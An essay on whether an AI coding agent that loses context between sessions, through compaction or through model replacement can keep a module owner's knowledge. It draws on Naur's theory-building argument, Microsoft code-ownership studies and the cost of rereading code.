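# Can an AI Agent With Limited Memory Keep the Knowledge of a Software Module It Owns?

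## What changes when the owner of a module is an AI agent?

A module is a part of a software system with its own boundary and interface, the calls through which the rest of the system uses it. Dividing a system into modules lets one person understand a part thoroughly without understanding the rest as deeply. The module owner is the person (or, lately, the agent) responsible for changing the module, answering questions about it and judging proposals that affect it. In many teams the role is informal and people just know whom to ask. Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, has written rules for the role that give a fair picture of the job.

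New code enters a Mozilla module only with approval from the owner or from a peer, a developer who shares the authority to approve changes. In return, the project expects the owner to respond to patches (proposed changes) from other people, document as much as possible, and maintain a shared understanding of where the module is going. Mozilla also considers the authority to decline a patch a necessary part of the role, and asks owners to write their reasons in the relevant bug report. Some refusals are temporary. If a good patch arrives too close to a release, the owner may postpone the review until the release is out.

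Mozilla separates the role of module owner from that of the person who looks after incoming bug reports. Someone can be excellent at tracking reports, passing them to the right people and making sure that test cases exist without being the right person to decide the code's direction. A coding agent that fixes one reported bug after another is useful, but it is not yet an owner in Mozilla's sense.

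Mozilla prefers candidates to have worked with a module for a while before taking it over, so that naming the owner is more a confirmation than an appointment. Somebody who rescues a neglected module earns thanks but not necessarily the title, because it takes time with the code to show the qualities the role needs. *On Firefox module ownership* (2016) is a short account by a developer who took over the Firefox module more than eleven years after writing a first patch for it. The module passed between people who had worked together on the same code. An earlier owner had reviewed that first patch, and the outgoing owner proposed the developer as successor.

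### How an agent works over time

An agent can take on the same role without any such history. It is built around a large language model, a neural network that takes in text and produces text. Training sets the network's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. In ordinary use the weights then stay fixed, so nothing the agent reads, tries or gets wrong on the job changes them.

An ordinary program called the harness runs the model. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model a prompt, and the model replies with either a final answer or a request to use a tool, for example to open a file or run the tests. The harness runs the tool, adds the output to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back, and this can repeat hundreds of times. The loop is very simple. In Ark, a small teaching agent presented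 in *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (Valente, 2026), it takes 18 lines of code. Most of the harness's work is deciding what to send. Valente explains that language models are stateless and retain nothing between requests, so the harness has to include the relevant history in every prompt.

Everything the agent has learned during a task is therefore text that has to fit in its context window, the limited amount of text a model can take into account at once. The window is measured in tokens (words or pieces of words) and includes the model's output as well as its input. *Context windows*, a page from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, compares the window to working memory and contrasts it with the much larger body of text used in training. Anthropic's recent models have a window of a million tokens, and its older ones have 200,000.

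A million-token window can hold several long novels, but the module has to share it with instructions, tool definitions, every file the agent opens and every page of test output. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, instruction files, saved notes and the names of tools load before the user types anything. Accuracy and recall also decline as the window fills, an effect Anthropic calls context rot. A larger window lets the agent put off deciding what to keep, but it still has to decide eventually.

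A session is one continuous run of an agent. When it ends, its working context is lost unless something saved it. An instance is one running copy of a model. Two instances of the same model share weights, so they have the same general skill at reading code, but neither has access to what the other learned while working. A single job may involve several instances. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes subagents, helpers that start with a fresh conversation, cannot see the main agent's earlier turns, and return only their final response. If a subagent spends an hour on an approach that fails and leaves this out of its response, the main agent never learns of it.

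Files, including the code, outlast the session, and an agent can write more of them. According to Anthropic, each Claude Code session begins with a fresh context window, and knowledge carries over to the next session through a memory file of instructions that people write and notes that the model writes for itself. Other agents have different arrangements, and how much any of these arrangements helps has to be tested.

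### Three breaks in continuity

An AI agent most obviously loses knowledge of its module when a session ends. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) describes the usual agent as episodic, meaning it takes a task, works on it, delivers a result and resets. The reset discards what the agent observed, which tool outputs it trusted and which sub-goals it abandoned. For an owner, losing the abandoned sub-goals is probably worst, because the failed attempts are missing from the finished code.

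This break need not be total. Anthropic's software can resume an old session with its full context, including the files the agent had read and the analysis it had done. OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, keeps whole sessions in a database, whereas Ark starts every run with an empty context, as Valente reports. But a resumed session starts with its context window already partly full. Years of work on a module will not fit in that window, so the harness eventually has to discard some of the context.

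That is compaction: replacing a long working context with a shorter summary or selection so that the agent can go on. It happens in the middle of a session, and the work continues with the same model on the same task, so a person watching the results may not notice that anything has changed. The methods differ quite a lot:

- Claude's agent software summarises the older messages and aims to keep recent exchanges and key decisions. Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may not survive. Developers can list what the summary should preserve, and Anthropic's sample list includes "Decisions made and the reasoning behind them".
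- Codex replaces the input with a smaller list of items, one of them encrypted. Bolin's account is that this item preserves the model's latent understanding of the conversation. A person cannot open it to check whether a particular reason is still there.
- Ark sends only its four most recent steps in full, along with a short list of the files it has read and the searches it has made.

Ding and colleagues warn that any such shortening can delete the one identifier or date that a later action needs, even when the resulting summary still does well on general tests of recall. Every sentence in a summary can be accurate while the detail needed to answer a later question is missing.

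Replacement by a newer model is a different sort of break, because the weights change. Vendors retire models, and a module can easily outlive several of them; Anthropic already lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 as deprecated. The files stay the same and the new model is usually more capable, but people fit notes and working arrangements to the weaknesses of a particular model. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up tasks too early when it was close to its context limit, so Anthropic's engineers built context resets into the harness. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* cites this fix, which the engineers later used with Claude Opus 4.5 as well, as an assumption that can go stale as models improve. Claude Code now has a command that searches a project's instruction files for, among other things, instructions written for older models.

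Claude Fable 5.1 can read the stored reasoning of Claude Opus 5 and earlier models, but Anthropic notes that none of those models can read the stored reasoning of Fable 5.1. A team that switches from Fable 5.1 back to an older model therefore loses the use of any reasoning Fable 5.1 stored in the meantime.

After compaction, the agent still has its weights, its files and a summary. After a session ends, it has only its weights and files. When a new model replaces the old one, the files carry over, and perhaps some of the old reasoning if the formats allow it.

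### Five kinds of owner knowledge

How much this matters depends on what an owner needs to know. Suppose that an online shop orders its stock from a supplier over the internet, and that a small retry module handles the orders that fail to go through. After a failure it waits 30 seconds and tries again, one order at a time. It waits because the supplier has a rate limit and rejects customers who send requests too often. Two years ago somebody built a parallel version that retried many orders at once. It was faster, but the team dropped it because orders began to arrive in the wrong sequence, with cancellations reaching the supplier before the orders they cancelled. If the supplier changes its rate limit, somebody should reconsider the 30-second wait.

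The owner of this module has five kinds of knowledge, and the code reveals them very unevenly.

| Kind of owner knowledge | In the invented retry module | What the code alone reveals |
|---|---|---|
| What the module does | Waits 30 seconds after a failure, then retries one order at a time | All of it, to a careful reader |
| Why it does so | The supplier's rate limit | The number 30, without the reason |
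| What people tried and rejected | Parallel retries, which broke the ordering | Nothing |
| When to reopen a decision | When the supplier changes its limit | Nothing |
| How to judge a new request | Whether, and how, to agree when someone asks for faster retries | Some of the facts, none of the judgement |

A good comment or a well-chosen name would improve the second row. A reader can infer most of the reason from a constant named "supplier minimum interval", but a bare 30 could equally be a guess or a leftover from debugging.

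No naming convention helps with the parallel version, because none of its code remains to be named. After a team removes a bad idea, the code looks as if nobody ever had it. A competent newcomer asked to speed up the retry module may well see the gap as an opportunity and suggest parallel retries first. The project's history might hold a trace of the old attempt, if anyone committed it.

The decision needs to be reopened when the supplier changes its terms, which happens outside the system. The shop's code stays the same and every test still passes, but the 30 seconds is now either longer than necessary or too short. Only someone who knows what the number depends on has a reason to check it.

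The owner needs all of this to judge a new request. Suppose the supplier doubles its rate limit and the sales team asks for faster retries. The owner can now shorten the wait, but parallel retries are still a bad idea because they failed due to ordering problems, not the rate limit. An owner who remembers only that "retries are slow because of the supplier" would correctly shorten the wait but wrongly allow parallel retries. Judgement also involves more than combining recorded facts. Mozilla's criteria for owners include the ability to evaluate how a change will affect other parts of the code and to weigh the needs of different users, and people disagree about whether anyone can fully write down that kind of ability.

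Each break damages the retry module in a different way. Suppose an agent discovers the ordering fault, goes back to sequential retries and finishes with all the tests passing. If it saves no note, the next instance inherits correct code but no warning about the fault. If compaction happens instead, the summary might read "kept sequential retries with a 30-second wait", which is true but omits the reasons for both choices. And if someone once wrote "never change the wait" in the memory file to stop an older model from making needless changes, a newer model may still follow that instruction long after the supplier has raised its limit.

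### What would count as keeping the knowledge

The question is whether a succession of instances, each starting from the records that earlier ones left, can do what one continuous owner does. This can be tested by giving both the same module and the same sequence of requests over several years, then comparing the changes they make, the answers they give when someone asks "why", and the proposals they turn down. The comparison doesn't depend on whether the instances are in some sense the same agent, and "knowledge" here means only that the agent can answer and act correctly when needed.

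In *Long-running Agents*, Osmani repeats Anthropic's comparison of the problem to a software project whose engineers work in shifts, each arriving with no memory of the shift before. An agent is worse off than these engineers in one respect, because they can call each other. If an instance's session has ended without a saved transcript, its successor can't ask it questions and has only what is on file.

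Human owners also forget things, get busy and leave, and Mozilla has provisions for modules that nobody is maintaining and for owners who have handed over to someone else. An AI agent should therefore be compared with a good human owner who has stayed with the module for years and has ordinary lapses, not with one who has perfect recall. Storing notes is not enough to meet that standard. When an instance that has never heard of the supplier is asked months later to make retries faster, a note about the supplier's limit helps only if the instance finds it and checks the current limit before changing the number.

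## What does a long-serving human owner know that the records do not say?

Experienced developers keep detailed knowledge of their code in their heads. In *Maintaining Mental Models*, LaToza, Venolia and DeLine (2006) interviewed eleven Microsoft developers, who could describe from memory their product's architecture, its history, who owned which part and what they still wanted to change. Almost none of this was written down, apart from occasional whiteboard sketches. The researchers also surveyed two random samples of 1,000 employees each and received usable answers from 104 developers in one and 176 in the other.

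In the first survey, 66% of respondents rated understanding the rationale behind a piece of code a serious problem, and none of the other 18 possible problems scored higher. 82% agreed that it takes a lot of effort to find out why code is implemented the way it is, and 73% said the same about finding out whether it was meant as a temporary workaround. In the retry module, for example, the 30-second wait could be a considered choice or a stopgap, and an owner who knows which can more easily decide whether to reconsider it. But even knowledge that is fully present in the code takes effort to extract. In the same survey, 69% found it hard to work out how code works, and 62% found it hard to work out what it is trying to accomplish.

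These developers mostly read code to understand it. On average, they spent 42% of that effort's time on the source itself, 20% in a debugger (a tool for stepping through a running program) and 16% on the comments and differences stored with earlier changes. If that failed, they rarely turned to the design documents, because it was easier to walk down the hall and ask a colleague. The documents sat on internal websites without a usable search, and a developer who found one still had to check the code to see whether the document was up to date.

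Developers who found an answer almost never wrote it down, so the next person had to repeat the search. Adding a comment meant checking the file out, editing it, checking it back in and perhaps triggering a review and a test run. Some interviewees also worried that what they had learned wasn't authoritative enough, or that a comment under their name would make them the expert. These reasons don't suggest that the knowledge was impossible to write down. An agent can search every document in a repository and add a comment in seconds, and it has no reputation to worry about. Part of the gap that LaToza and colleagues found may therefore reflect how people worked in 2006.

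The evidence is less clear on how bad the documents were. Interviewees said that people wrote them to organise their thoughts before a large change and seldom read them afterwards. Survey respondents, however, said that their teams kept 51% of their internal design documents and 61% of their documents about issues between teams up to date. The researchers could not reconcile the interviews with the survey.

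Human owners forget too. In the same research, 17% of developers said that understanding code they had written a while ago was a serious problem. The figure for code somebody else wrote was 56%, so having written the code evidently helps. But the question did not specify how long "a while" was, and people may not notice what they have forgotten. Interruptions also disrupt memory within a single day. Of the respondents, 62% complained that teammates or managers often asked them to switch tasks, and a developer who comes back and misremembers a decision can introduce a bug. An agent that has just gone through compaction runs a similar risk.

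Most owners also don't stay for decades. Respondents had spent an average of 2.6 years on their current code base, although 32% reported six years or more. Almost every team had a historian, often the lead developer, who had been with the code longest and answered everyone's questions. The team loses that help when the historian is busy or leaves. Some teams avoided personal ownership because it made individuals too indispensable, and one interviewee complained that it led to "too much passion around the code". An owner who is fond of an old design may know exactly why it exists but be the wrong person to decide whether to reconsider it.

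### Naur's argument that nobody can write it all down

The computer scientist Peter Naur thought that more diligent documentation would not solve the problem. In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), he observes that a program supports some activity in the world and that the activity keeps changing, so programming always includes modifying existing programs. He believes that programmers' main product is their own understanding of how the program deals with the world, which he calls a theory, and that the code and documents are secondary. People who think of programming as producing text miss this, and expect modifications to take little effort because text is easy to edit.

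He takes this sense of "theory" from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's *The Concept of Mind*. On Ryle's account, someone can do a thing intelligently, such as fish or tell a joke, without consulting any rules. Following a rule is itself something people do well or badly, so if acting well always required a rule, following that rule well would require another, and so on without end. A person who has a theory can act well and can also explain what they are doing, answer questions about it and argue about it. Mozilla expects much the same of its module owners, who have to give reasons when they decline a patch.

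Naur argues that having Newton's theory of mechanics takes more than knowing that force equals mass times acceleration. A person also has to understand how the law applies to pendulums and planets, and to recognise similar cases. He holds that nobody can reduce this kind of similarity to a list of criteria, just as nobody can for faces, tunes or the taste of wine. If he is right, nobody can fully express a theory as rules, because the reader would still need to recognise which situations the rules fit.

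According to Naur, a programmer who has the theory of a program can do three things that go beyond what is in the documents:

- Explain how the program relates to the world. The owner of the retry module can say which fact about the supplier lies behind the 30-second wait, and which facts about the supplier the code can safely ignore.
- Justify each part of the program. The owner can give reasons for the wait and can say why those reasons are the relevant ones. Naur thinks that however many design rules and estimates a justification contains, it ends in the programmer's direct, intuitive knowledge.
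- Respond constructively when someone asks for a change. The owner sees which existing facility the new demand resembles and designs the change to fit.

These abilities cover most of the five kinds of owner knowledge. Knowing when to reopen a decision depends on seeing how the code relates to the world. Naur says the least about what people tried and rejected, but he says that simplicity and good structure make sense only by comparison with other programs that would have behaved the same way, and that those other programs "exist only as possibilities in the programmer's understanding".

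### The compiler and the death of a program

Naur supports his view with two cases that he either experienced himself or heard about from people directly involved. The better known one concerns a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions. Group A had written a compiler that worked very well. Group B wanted one for a slightly larger language on a different computer and decided to start from group A's. Group B had the annotated code, much written discussion of the design, and a contract entitling it to personal advice from group A.

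Group B worked out how to add the new features and sent its proposals to group A for review. In several major cases, the proposals did not use facilities that the compiler already had and that its documentation discussed at length. Group B instead designed patches that would have destroyed the compiler's power and simplicity. Group A spotted this instantly and suggested simple solutions within the existing structure.

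With this help, group B got the compiler it wanted. Other programmers in the same organisation later took over the compiler without guidance from group A. About ten years later, a member of group A learned that its original structure was still visible, but that additions of many different kinds had made the structure entirely ineffective.

The other case is a system of about 200,000 lines for monitoring industrial production. The programmers who installed it and traced its faults had worked on it full time for several years, starting at the design stage. They relied almost entirely on their own knowledge and the annotated code, and couldn't imagine any further documentation that would be useful to them. Programmers at the customers' sites had documentation and full guidance from the producer's staff, but they still regularly ran into difficulties because they had not properly understood the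 documentation. The experienced programmers could easily resolve these difficulties.

The two cases suggest that people can have a document without knowing when it applies, and that an experienced owner can very quickly tell them when it does. Neither case shows that the owner's knowledge was impossible to write down. The documentation discussed the facilities that group B overlooked, and Naur doesn't say how carefully group B had read it, or whether group A would have kept the structure intact through ten years of the same demands.

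Naur concludes that a program is alive while a team that possesses its theory controls the changes, and that it dies when that team dissolves. A dead program can keep running and producing useful results, so people may not notice until somebody asks for a modification and nobody can answer intelligently. New programmers can keep a program alive by working closely with those who already have the theory, much as a music student learns by playing under a teacher. They cannot do it from the code and documents alone, and Naur calls reviving a program that way "strictly impossible".

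A few lines later he says only that revival is "at best costly" and may produce a theory that differs from the original and doesn't quite match the code. He would rather let a new team discard the old code and solve the problem afresh. An agent that starts each session with nothing but files can never own a module if revival from records is impossible. If revival is only laborious and imperfect, whether the agent can own one depends on how much work revival takes and how often the imperfections lead to a bad decision.

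### Do modules with a clear owner have fewer defects?

If the owner's theory matters as much as Naur thinks, a module's quality should fall when many people who lack that theory change it. In *Don’t Touch My Code! Examining the Effects of Ownership on Software Quality*, Bird, Nagappan and colleagues looked for this effect in Windows Vista and Windows 7. For each binary, a compiled file that makes up one component of the system, they measured ownership as the top contributor's share of the changes. They counted anyone responsible for less than 5% of the changes as a minor contributor.

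They then calculated how closely these measures followed the number of failures before and after release, using Spearman's rank correlation. A value of 1 means that binaries which rank higher on one measure always rank higher on the other, −1 means that they always rank lower, and 0 means there is no such pattern. Wilson (2011), in *Don't Touch My Code!*, a review of the research, reproduces the results, including these:

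| Measure | Vista, before release | Vista, after release | Windows 7, before release | Windows 7, after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of minor contributors | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.25 |
| Top contributor's share of changes | −0.49 | −0.49 | −0.29 | −0.02 |
| Size of the code | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.26 |

The number of minor contributors correlated very strongly with failures before release, more strongly than code size did. The top contributor's share correlated less strongly, and its correlation with Windows 7 failures after release was not statistically significant. All the figures in that last column are low, partly because many Windows 7 binaries had no reported failures yet. Even after controlling for other known influences on quality, Bird and colleagues found more failures in binaries with more minor contributors. They recommended that outsiders discuss a change with developers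 who know the binary, and that reviewers examine outsiders' changes more strictly. Group B had a similar arrangement with group A.

Later studies have had mixed results. In *Code Ownership and Software Quality*, Greiler, Herzig and Czerwonka (2015) examined individual files and directories in Office, Office365, Exchange and Windows, and confirmed that ownership correlates with quality. They also trained a classifier to identify files with at least one bug from ownership data alone. Typically, about 74% of the files it flagged had a bug, but it found only 38% of the buggy files. For directories, it found 60%, with similar precision.

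Outside Microsoft the effect is much weaker. *Code ownership in open-source software* (Foucault, Falleri and Blanc, 2014) repeated the analysis on seven open-source Java projects. At best, fewer than half of the projects showed a significant correlation between ownership and faults, and the relationship disappeared once module size was taken into account. Foucault and colleagues attribute the difference to the way open-source developers divide the work and to the presence of "heroes" who do a very large part of it. Greiler and colleagues object that earlier researchers kept the 5% threshold for single files, which have far fewer contributors than a Windows binary. The objection is fair, but Foucault and colleagues also looked at whole packages of files, which are closer in size to binaries. Earlier, *An Analysis of the Effect of Code Ownership on Software Quality* (Gall, Devanbu and colleagues,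 2010) had found a relationship of varying strength in Windows Vista, the Eclipse programming environment and Firefox.

It is hard to say how much of this has to do with knowledge. Naur complained that a study of a large commercial system with 500 programmers recorded nothing about how long each had worked on it. The ownership researchers did better by counting each person's changes, but they didn't measure what anybody knew. Greiler and colleagues assume that a main contributor also feels responsible for the code, reviews other people's changes and writes tests. An agent could do those things without remembering anything.

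Because researchers assign changes to names, the measure would also treat a module changed only by one agent account as perfectly owned, even if each session began with no knowledge of the last. Such a module might have as few defects as a well-owned module, or as many as one with hundreds of minor contributors. Finding out which would help to separate the effect of memory from the effect of responsibility.

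### Can a language model have a theory of a program?

Naur was writing about people, and programmers now disagree about what his essay implies for AI agents. Dave (2025), in *Go read Peter Naur's "Programming as Theory Building" and then come back*, argues that language models cannot have a theory. He relies on a passage in which Ryle compares building a theory to making a path. A farmer can stroll along a path he has made, but making it took digging and hauling gravel. Similarly, someone who has a theory can set it out in prose, but doing so is different from the work of arriving at it. Dave argues that language models train on the prose and never do that work. They can appear to explain a program and answer questions about it, but he considers this an illusion. *Programming as Theory Building (and What 2026 Might Demand)* (2025) similarly argues that agents do "not really" build theories,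 and that people who describe them as thinking or knowing are projecting.

The comparison with the path is a stronger objection to a bare model than to an agent. An agent fixing a bug reads the code, guesses at the cause, runs a test, finds that the guess was wrong and tries another, which looks a lot like digging. Goedecke makes this case in *Programming (with AI agents) as theory building*. He agrees with Naur that the engineer's understanding is the main product of the work, but thinks agents can develop such an understanding too. Their logs are full of hypotheses about how the system works and attempts to confirm or disprove them. When he debugs, he usually races one or more agents, and sometimes they win. He refuses to believe that anyone can debug a million-line codebase without building a theory of it.

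Goedecke puts less weight on agents' ability to make working changes. An agent might do this by matching the code to similar programs in its training data, or by forming a local theory that is good enough until too many changes pile up. He finds that agents do well on ordinary applications and can believe that they might struggle with truly strange ones. He doesn't much care whether their theories are "real" or a synthetic equivalent, as long as the agent tests its hypotheses and answers questions about the system correctly.

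The way he works, though, shows that he owns the system. He runs two or three agents at a time, rejects about 80% of what they produce because it doesn't fit his picture of the system, and uses about half of the rest. This puts him in group A's position and the agents in group B's. These are one engineer's rough figures from the time of GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model since replaced by newer ones, so the rejection rate may well have fallen.

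Goedecke worries most that agents cannot retain a theory from one session to the next, so they must keep reconstructing it, which Naur advised people to avoid. An agent can build a theory while it works, but the next session starts with only a written description. Goedecke thinks Naur overstated the case for rewriting, at least for large programs, but he agrees that reconstructing a theory is difficult and that documentation helps only a little. He hopes for agents that can change their own weights, or for contexts long enough to hold weeks of work.

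People disagree about how useful that description can be. Miller, who defends Naur, quotes a critic's claim that better documentation can communicate "everything necessary for the maintenance and modification of programs". Miller thinks readers underestimate Naur because Naur took for granted Ryle's distinction, roughly, between knowing how to do something and knowing that something is the case. For example, learning facts about the violin is not enough to make someone a violinist.

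*Holding A Theory* takes a position in between. It argues that a theory is spread across people, organisations, source files, documents and running systems, and that the code passes on part of it. It says language models lack a theory of the program and tend to extend the program in odd ways, but are unusually good at following the traces of a theory in existing code. Its explanation of what went wrong with the compiler is plausible: group B had the same information as group A but didn't know which parts mattered for the task. If that is right, designers could help a lot by documenting where they expect a design to grow. An agent with the whole manual in its context window could still make group B's mistake by reading about a facility and failing to connect it with the request.

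Ryle's division also affects a model differently than a set of notes. If Naur is right that nobody can write down what makes two faces alike, a written list of rules can't capture the resemblance, but a neural network can still learn to recognise faces from examples. A language model likewise comes to a module with a broad sense, stored in its weights, of which programming situations resemble each other. It lacks the history of this particular module, such as the supplier's limit and the failure of the parallel version, but people can write down much of that as plain facts.

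So Naur's argument is stronger against the idea that a memory file could contain the theory than against the idea that a model could form one with the file's help. The hard cases are those where the owner's sense of similarity comes from experience with the module itself. An owner who has seen several harmless-looking changes upset the order of messages may be suspicious of the next one but unable to say why. Nothing in the model's general training would prompt that suspicion, and the owner can't put it in the notes.

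### Human successors learn from records too

LaToza and colleagues report that newcomers were much more likely than other team members to read the team's design documents. Their teams also gave them low-risk bugs to fix to help them learn the code, reviewed their early changes with extra care and often assigned them a mentor, who in many cases was the team historian. Naur's group B could consult the people who wrote the compiler. In both cases the successors had written records, practice and someone to ask, whereas an agent may have only the records and practice.

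Comparing the agent only with a successor who has a mentor would therefore be unfair. Some people take over a module after everyone who understood it has left, and they too have only the files to work from. Naur would call that module dead, and he would be as pessimistic about the human as about the agent.

A person who takes over an abandoned module has to struggle through it only once, and after a year of working on it knows it as an owner does. An agent in its hundredth session is still in the position of a successor and has to learn the module again, though records from earlier sessions can make this easier each time.

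### Which of Naur's premises can be tested?

The interviews at Microsoft support Naur's empirical claim that owners know things no record contains. They show that developers had not written some of their knowledge down, but not that it was impossible to do so.

An experiment could also test whether records are enough for a good modification. Several newcomers, human or artificial, would make the same extension to a well-documented module. Some would have only the records, while others could also question the owner. Reviewers who know the module, but not who wrote which change, would have to judge how well each change fits the design. Tests can't settle this, because many different changes can produce the same correct behaviour and, as Naur points out, only some of them fit. A third group could receive the records with the relevant page marked. If the trouble with Naur's group B was that it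 didn't know what mattered, marking the page should remove most of the disadvantage of having no owner to question.

The claim that no document could express the whole theory is much harder to test, because Naur's defenders can attribute a newcomer's success to what the newcomer already knew, and his critics can blame a failure on the documentation. The claim may not matter so much to a module owner. Even if Naur is right, his critic could also be right that people can write down enough of the theory for maintenance.

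Naur advised discarding a dead program rather than reviving it because he thought that building a theory to fit an existing text was slow and frustrating for people. He gave no figures comparing the effort involved. An agent can read the old program and write a replacement quickly, so it isn't obvious whether reviving or replacing it now takes less effort.

Whether a model can "have" a theory is partly a question of definition. If having a theory means being able to explain a program, justify it and modify it sensibly, an examiner can check all of that. Naur, however, describes a theory as "inextricably bound to human beings". If that is part of the definition, no test of an agent's work will settle whether a model has one, and the answer will not affect the quality of the retry module.

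One testable question in the dispute between Dave and Goedecke is whether doing the work gives an agent anything it couldn't get from a record of the work. An experimenter can compare an instance that worked through a project with a fresh instance of the same model that has only the files. In one such experiment, the fresh agent did as well when it had the full record. The comparison is most informative when the requests go beyond what the note-takers anticipated. In the retry module, a note that parallel retries break the ordering is enough to answer a request for parallel retries. If someone instead asks to split the failed orders between two servers, each retrying one order at a time, a cancellation could overtake its order in the same way, but the reader would have to recognize that the two cases are alike.

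## Can an agent rebuild the knowledge by rereading the code and its history?

The most obvious way for an agent to know its module is to reread all of the code and its history at the start of every session. The code will show what the module does, and the history may explain some of the reasons. Earlier instances don't have to prepare anything for this, so any more elaborate method should have to work better than rereading.

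### What does rereading cost?

A module of 20,000 lines, at an assumed average of 10 tokens per line, comes to 200,000 tokens. Code with long names and many comments will have a higher average. The module would fill the context window of Anthropic's older models, but only a fifth of Claude Opus 5.5's million-token window. According to Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5.5*, input costs $4 per million tokens, so one reading costs 80 cents.

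But each session costs more than one reading of the code, because the harness resends the whole prompt at every step. In a session of 100 steps, the model receives 20 million tokens of the same code, which would cost $80.

Providers reduce this cost with prompt caching. Härtel (2026), in *Agentic Repository Mining*, explains that a developer can mark the opening part of a prompt that stays the same between calls. The provider then charges less for the repeated part, and the model behaves as before. For Opus 5.5 the reduced rate is $0.20 per million tokens, a twentieth of the normal price. Storing the text in the cache the first time costs a quarter more than ordinary input, according to Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5* and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

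The table assumes the same surcharge for four newer models. The other prices for Claude Fable 5.2 come from TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), and those for the two GPT-6.2 models come from Hardwareluxx's *GPT-6.2 Astra und Sol*.

| Model | One reading of the module | One session of 100 steps, with caching | 300 sessions, with caching | 300 sessions, without caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
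| GPT-6.2 Sol | $0.40 | $2.48 | $744 | $12,000 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $0.80 | $4.96 | $1,488 | $24,000 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $1.60 | $5.96 | $1,788 | $48,000 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $1.60 | $9.92 | $2,976 | $48,000 |

These figures cover only the module's text. The agent's output, the test results and the growing conversation cost extra. Cached text also expires, so resuming a session after a long break means paying full price to read the module again. Even so, a few thousand dollars for 300 sessions is little compared with an engineer's salary, so cost is not a serious objection for a module of this size.

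Size is a harder limit, because a system ten times as large would come to two million tokens and wouldn't fit in any of these windows. The price can also jump well before the window is full. On GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI doubles the input and cache rates for prompts of more than 272,000 tokens. At 10 tokens per line, the module leaves 72,000 tokens for work below that threshold, but at 14 tokens per line it exceeds the threshold on its own. TecAdmin reports that Fable 5.2 has no such increase.

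### Does the agent use everything it has read?

A model can have a passage in its context and still fail to use it. Anthropic calls the decline in accuracy as the context grows context rot, and it has become less severe in recent models, at least on tests of finding information in the context. In one such test, MRCR v2, a very long conversation contains several near-identical requests, and the model must reproduce its answer to a particular one. On the version with eight such requests and about a million tokens, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 18.5% and Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, scored 76%, according to a secondary source, Headless Mode's *Claude Opus 4.6*.

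That is a large improvement in a few months, and Anthropic has released several Opus models since. But a model that was recently among the best still lost about a quarter of the marks when its window was full. The module in the example takes up a fifth of the window at the start, which should be easier, although every file and test run fills more of it.

A long context window can also save work. In Anthropic's *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6*, a customer reports that raising the limit from 200,000 to 500,000 tokens made its agent use fewer tokens overall, which the customer attributes to less overhead. The testimonial is on a vendor's page and includes no measure of accuracy, but an agent that compacts its context less often plausibly spends less time rereading files.

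However, finding a passage is the easier part of an owner's job. MRCR specifies which answer to fetch, but a request to split the failed orders between two servers doesn't mention the old ordering fault. An agent could score 100% on MRCR and still not notice that the fault is relevant to the request.

### Searching instead of reading everything

A human engineer with a question about old code normally searches for a name, opens a few files and looks at the relevant changes. Härtel tested whether agents can do the same using ordinary shell commands, including those of git, which most teams use to store their code's history.

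The experiment used four classification tasks for which human researchers had already labelled the answers. One task was to decide whether a changed line was part of a bug fix. Another was to decide whether a commit (a recorded set of changes) was meant to correct a fault, adapt the software or improve it. Plain models received context that Härtel had prepared, which for classifying commits was just the commit message. The agents could explore the full repository for up to 50 steps.

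Neither the agents nor the plain models were clearly more accurate. The agents cost 1.2 to 3.2 times as much, but none ran out of context. The plain models failed in 29 runs, mostly because the prepared material was too long for the context window. An agent that searches reads only the material it selects, so its cost depends much less on the size of the repository. Searching is therefore the natural choice for the two-million-token system.

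The agents in this experiment, which ran in April 2026, used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Mistral Large 3, which were already old models. Current agents are probably better at exploring. But the tasks were easier than an owner's in one respect, because each agent began with a particular line, comment, commit or repository to classify. An agent asked to speed up the retry module has no such pointer to the failed parallel version. It will probably search for "retry" and look up who last changed the number 30. If somebody committed the parallel version and later removed it, the evidence is in the history, but the agent has to think to search deleted code for an attempt it has no reason to suspect.

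Härtel also examined 100 cases in which at least two of the approaches disagreed with the human label. In some of them, the label was doubtful because the people who assigned it had seen too little of the context. An agent that can read more of the context may sometimes be right where they were wrong.

### What does the history contain?

Good searching can only find the reasons for a change if somebody recorded them. In *Recovering Fine-Grained Code Change Rationale from Multiple Software Artifacts*, Sun, Saha and colleagues (2026) checked this for 63 commits from five widely used Java projects (Spring Boot, Apache Dubbo, OkHttp, JUnit4 and Retrofit). For each commit, they collected the message, the comments in the changed code, and any linked issues (discussions of faults or requested changes), pull requests (proposed changes, with their own discussions) and code reviews. Two annotators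 labelled every sentence that gave a reason for the change.

Sun and colleagues took their labels from a taxonomy that Al Safwan and colleagues had developed from the literature, surveys and interviews with practitioners. The taxonomy divides the rationale for a change into 15 components. Sun and colleagues set aside five that anyone can get from version-control data, such as the time of the change, and one that overlapped too much with another. They searched for the remaining nine and found seven.

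| Component | Commits with it anywhere in the records (of 63) | Commits with it in the message | Where the sentences were |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal: what the change should achieve | 61 | 60 | Mostly commit messages and pull requests |
| Need: why the change was necessary | 34 | 10 | Mostly issues and pull requests |
| Alternatives: options discussed but not used | 9 | 0 | Issues, pull requests and code reviews |
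| Selected alternative: the option used | 4 | 0 | Code reviews, pull requests and an issue |
| Validation: evidence that the change works | 2 | 0 | Pull requests |
| Side effects | 2 | 0 | A code review and a pull request |
| Maturity stage | 1 | 0 | An issue |
| Constraints | 0 | 0 | Nowhere |
| Dependency | 0 | 0 | Nowhere |

An agent that reads only the code and the commit messages will therefore learn what nearly every change was for, but will often miss why anybody wanted it. It will learn nothing about rejected alternatives from the messages. The comments in the code help surprisingly little. Of 141 sets of comments that Sun and colleagues examined, 12 contained any rationale for the commit in question. (A comment could still explain some older decision, which this count would leave out.)

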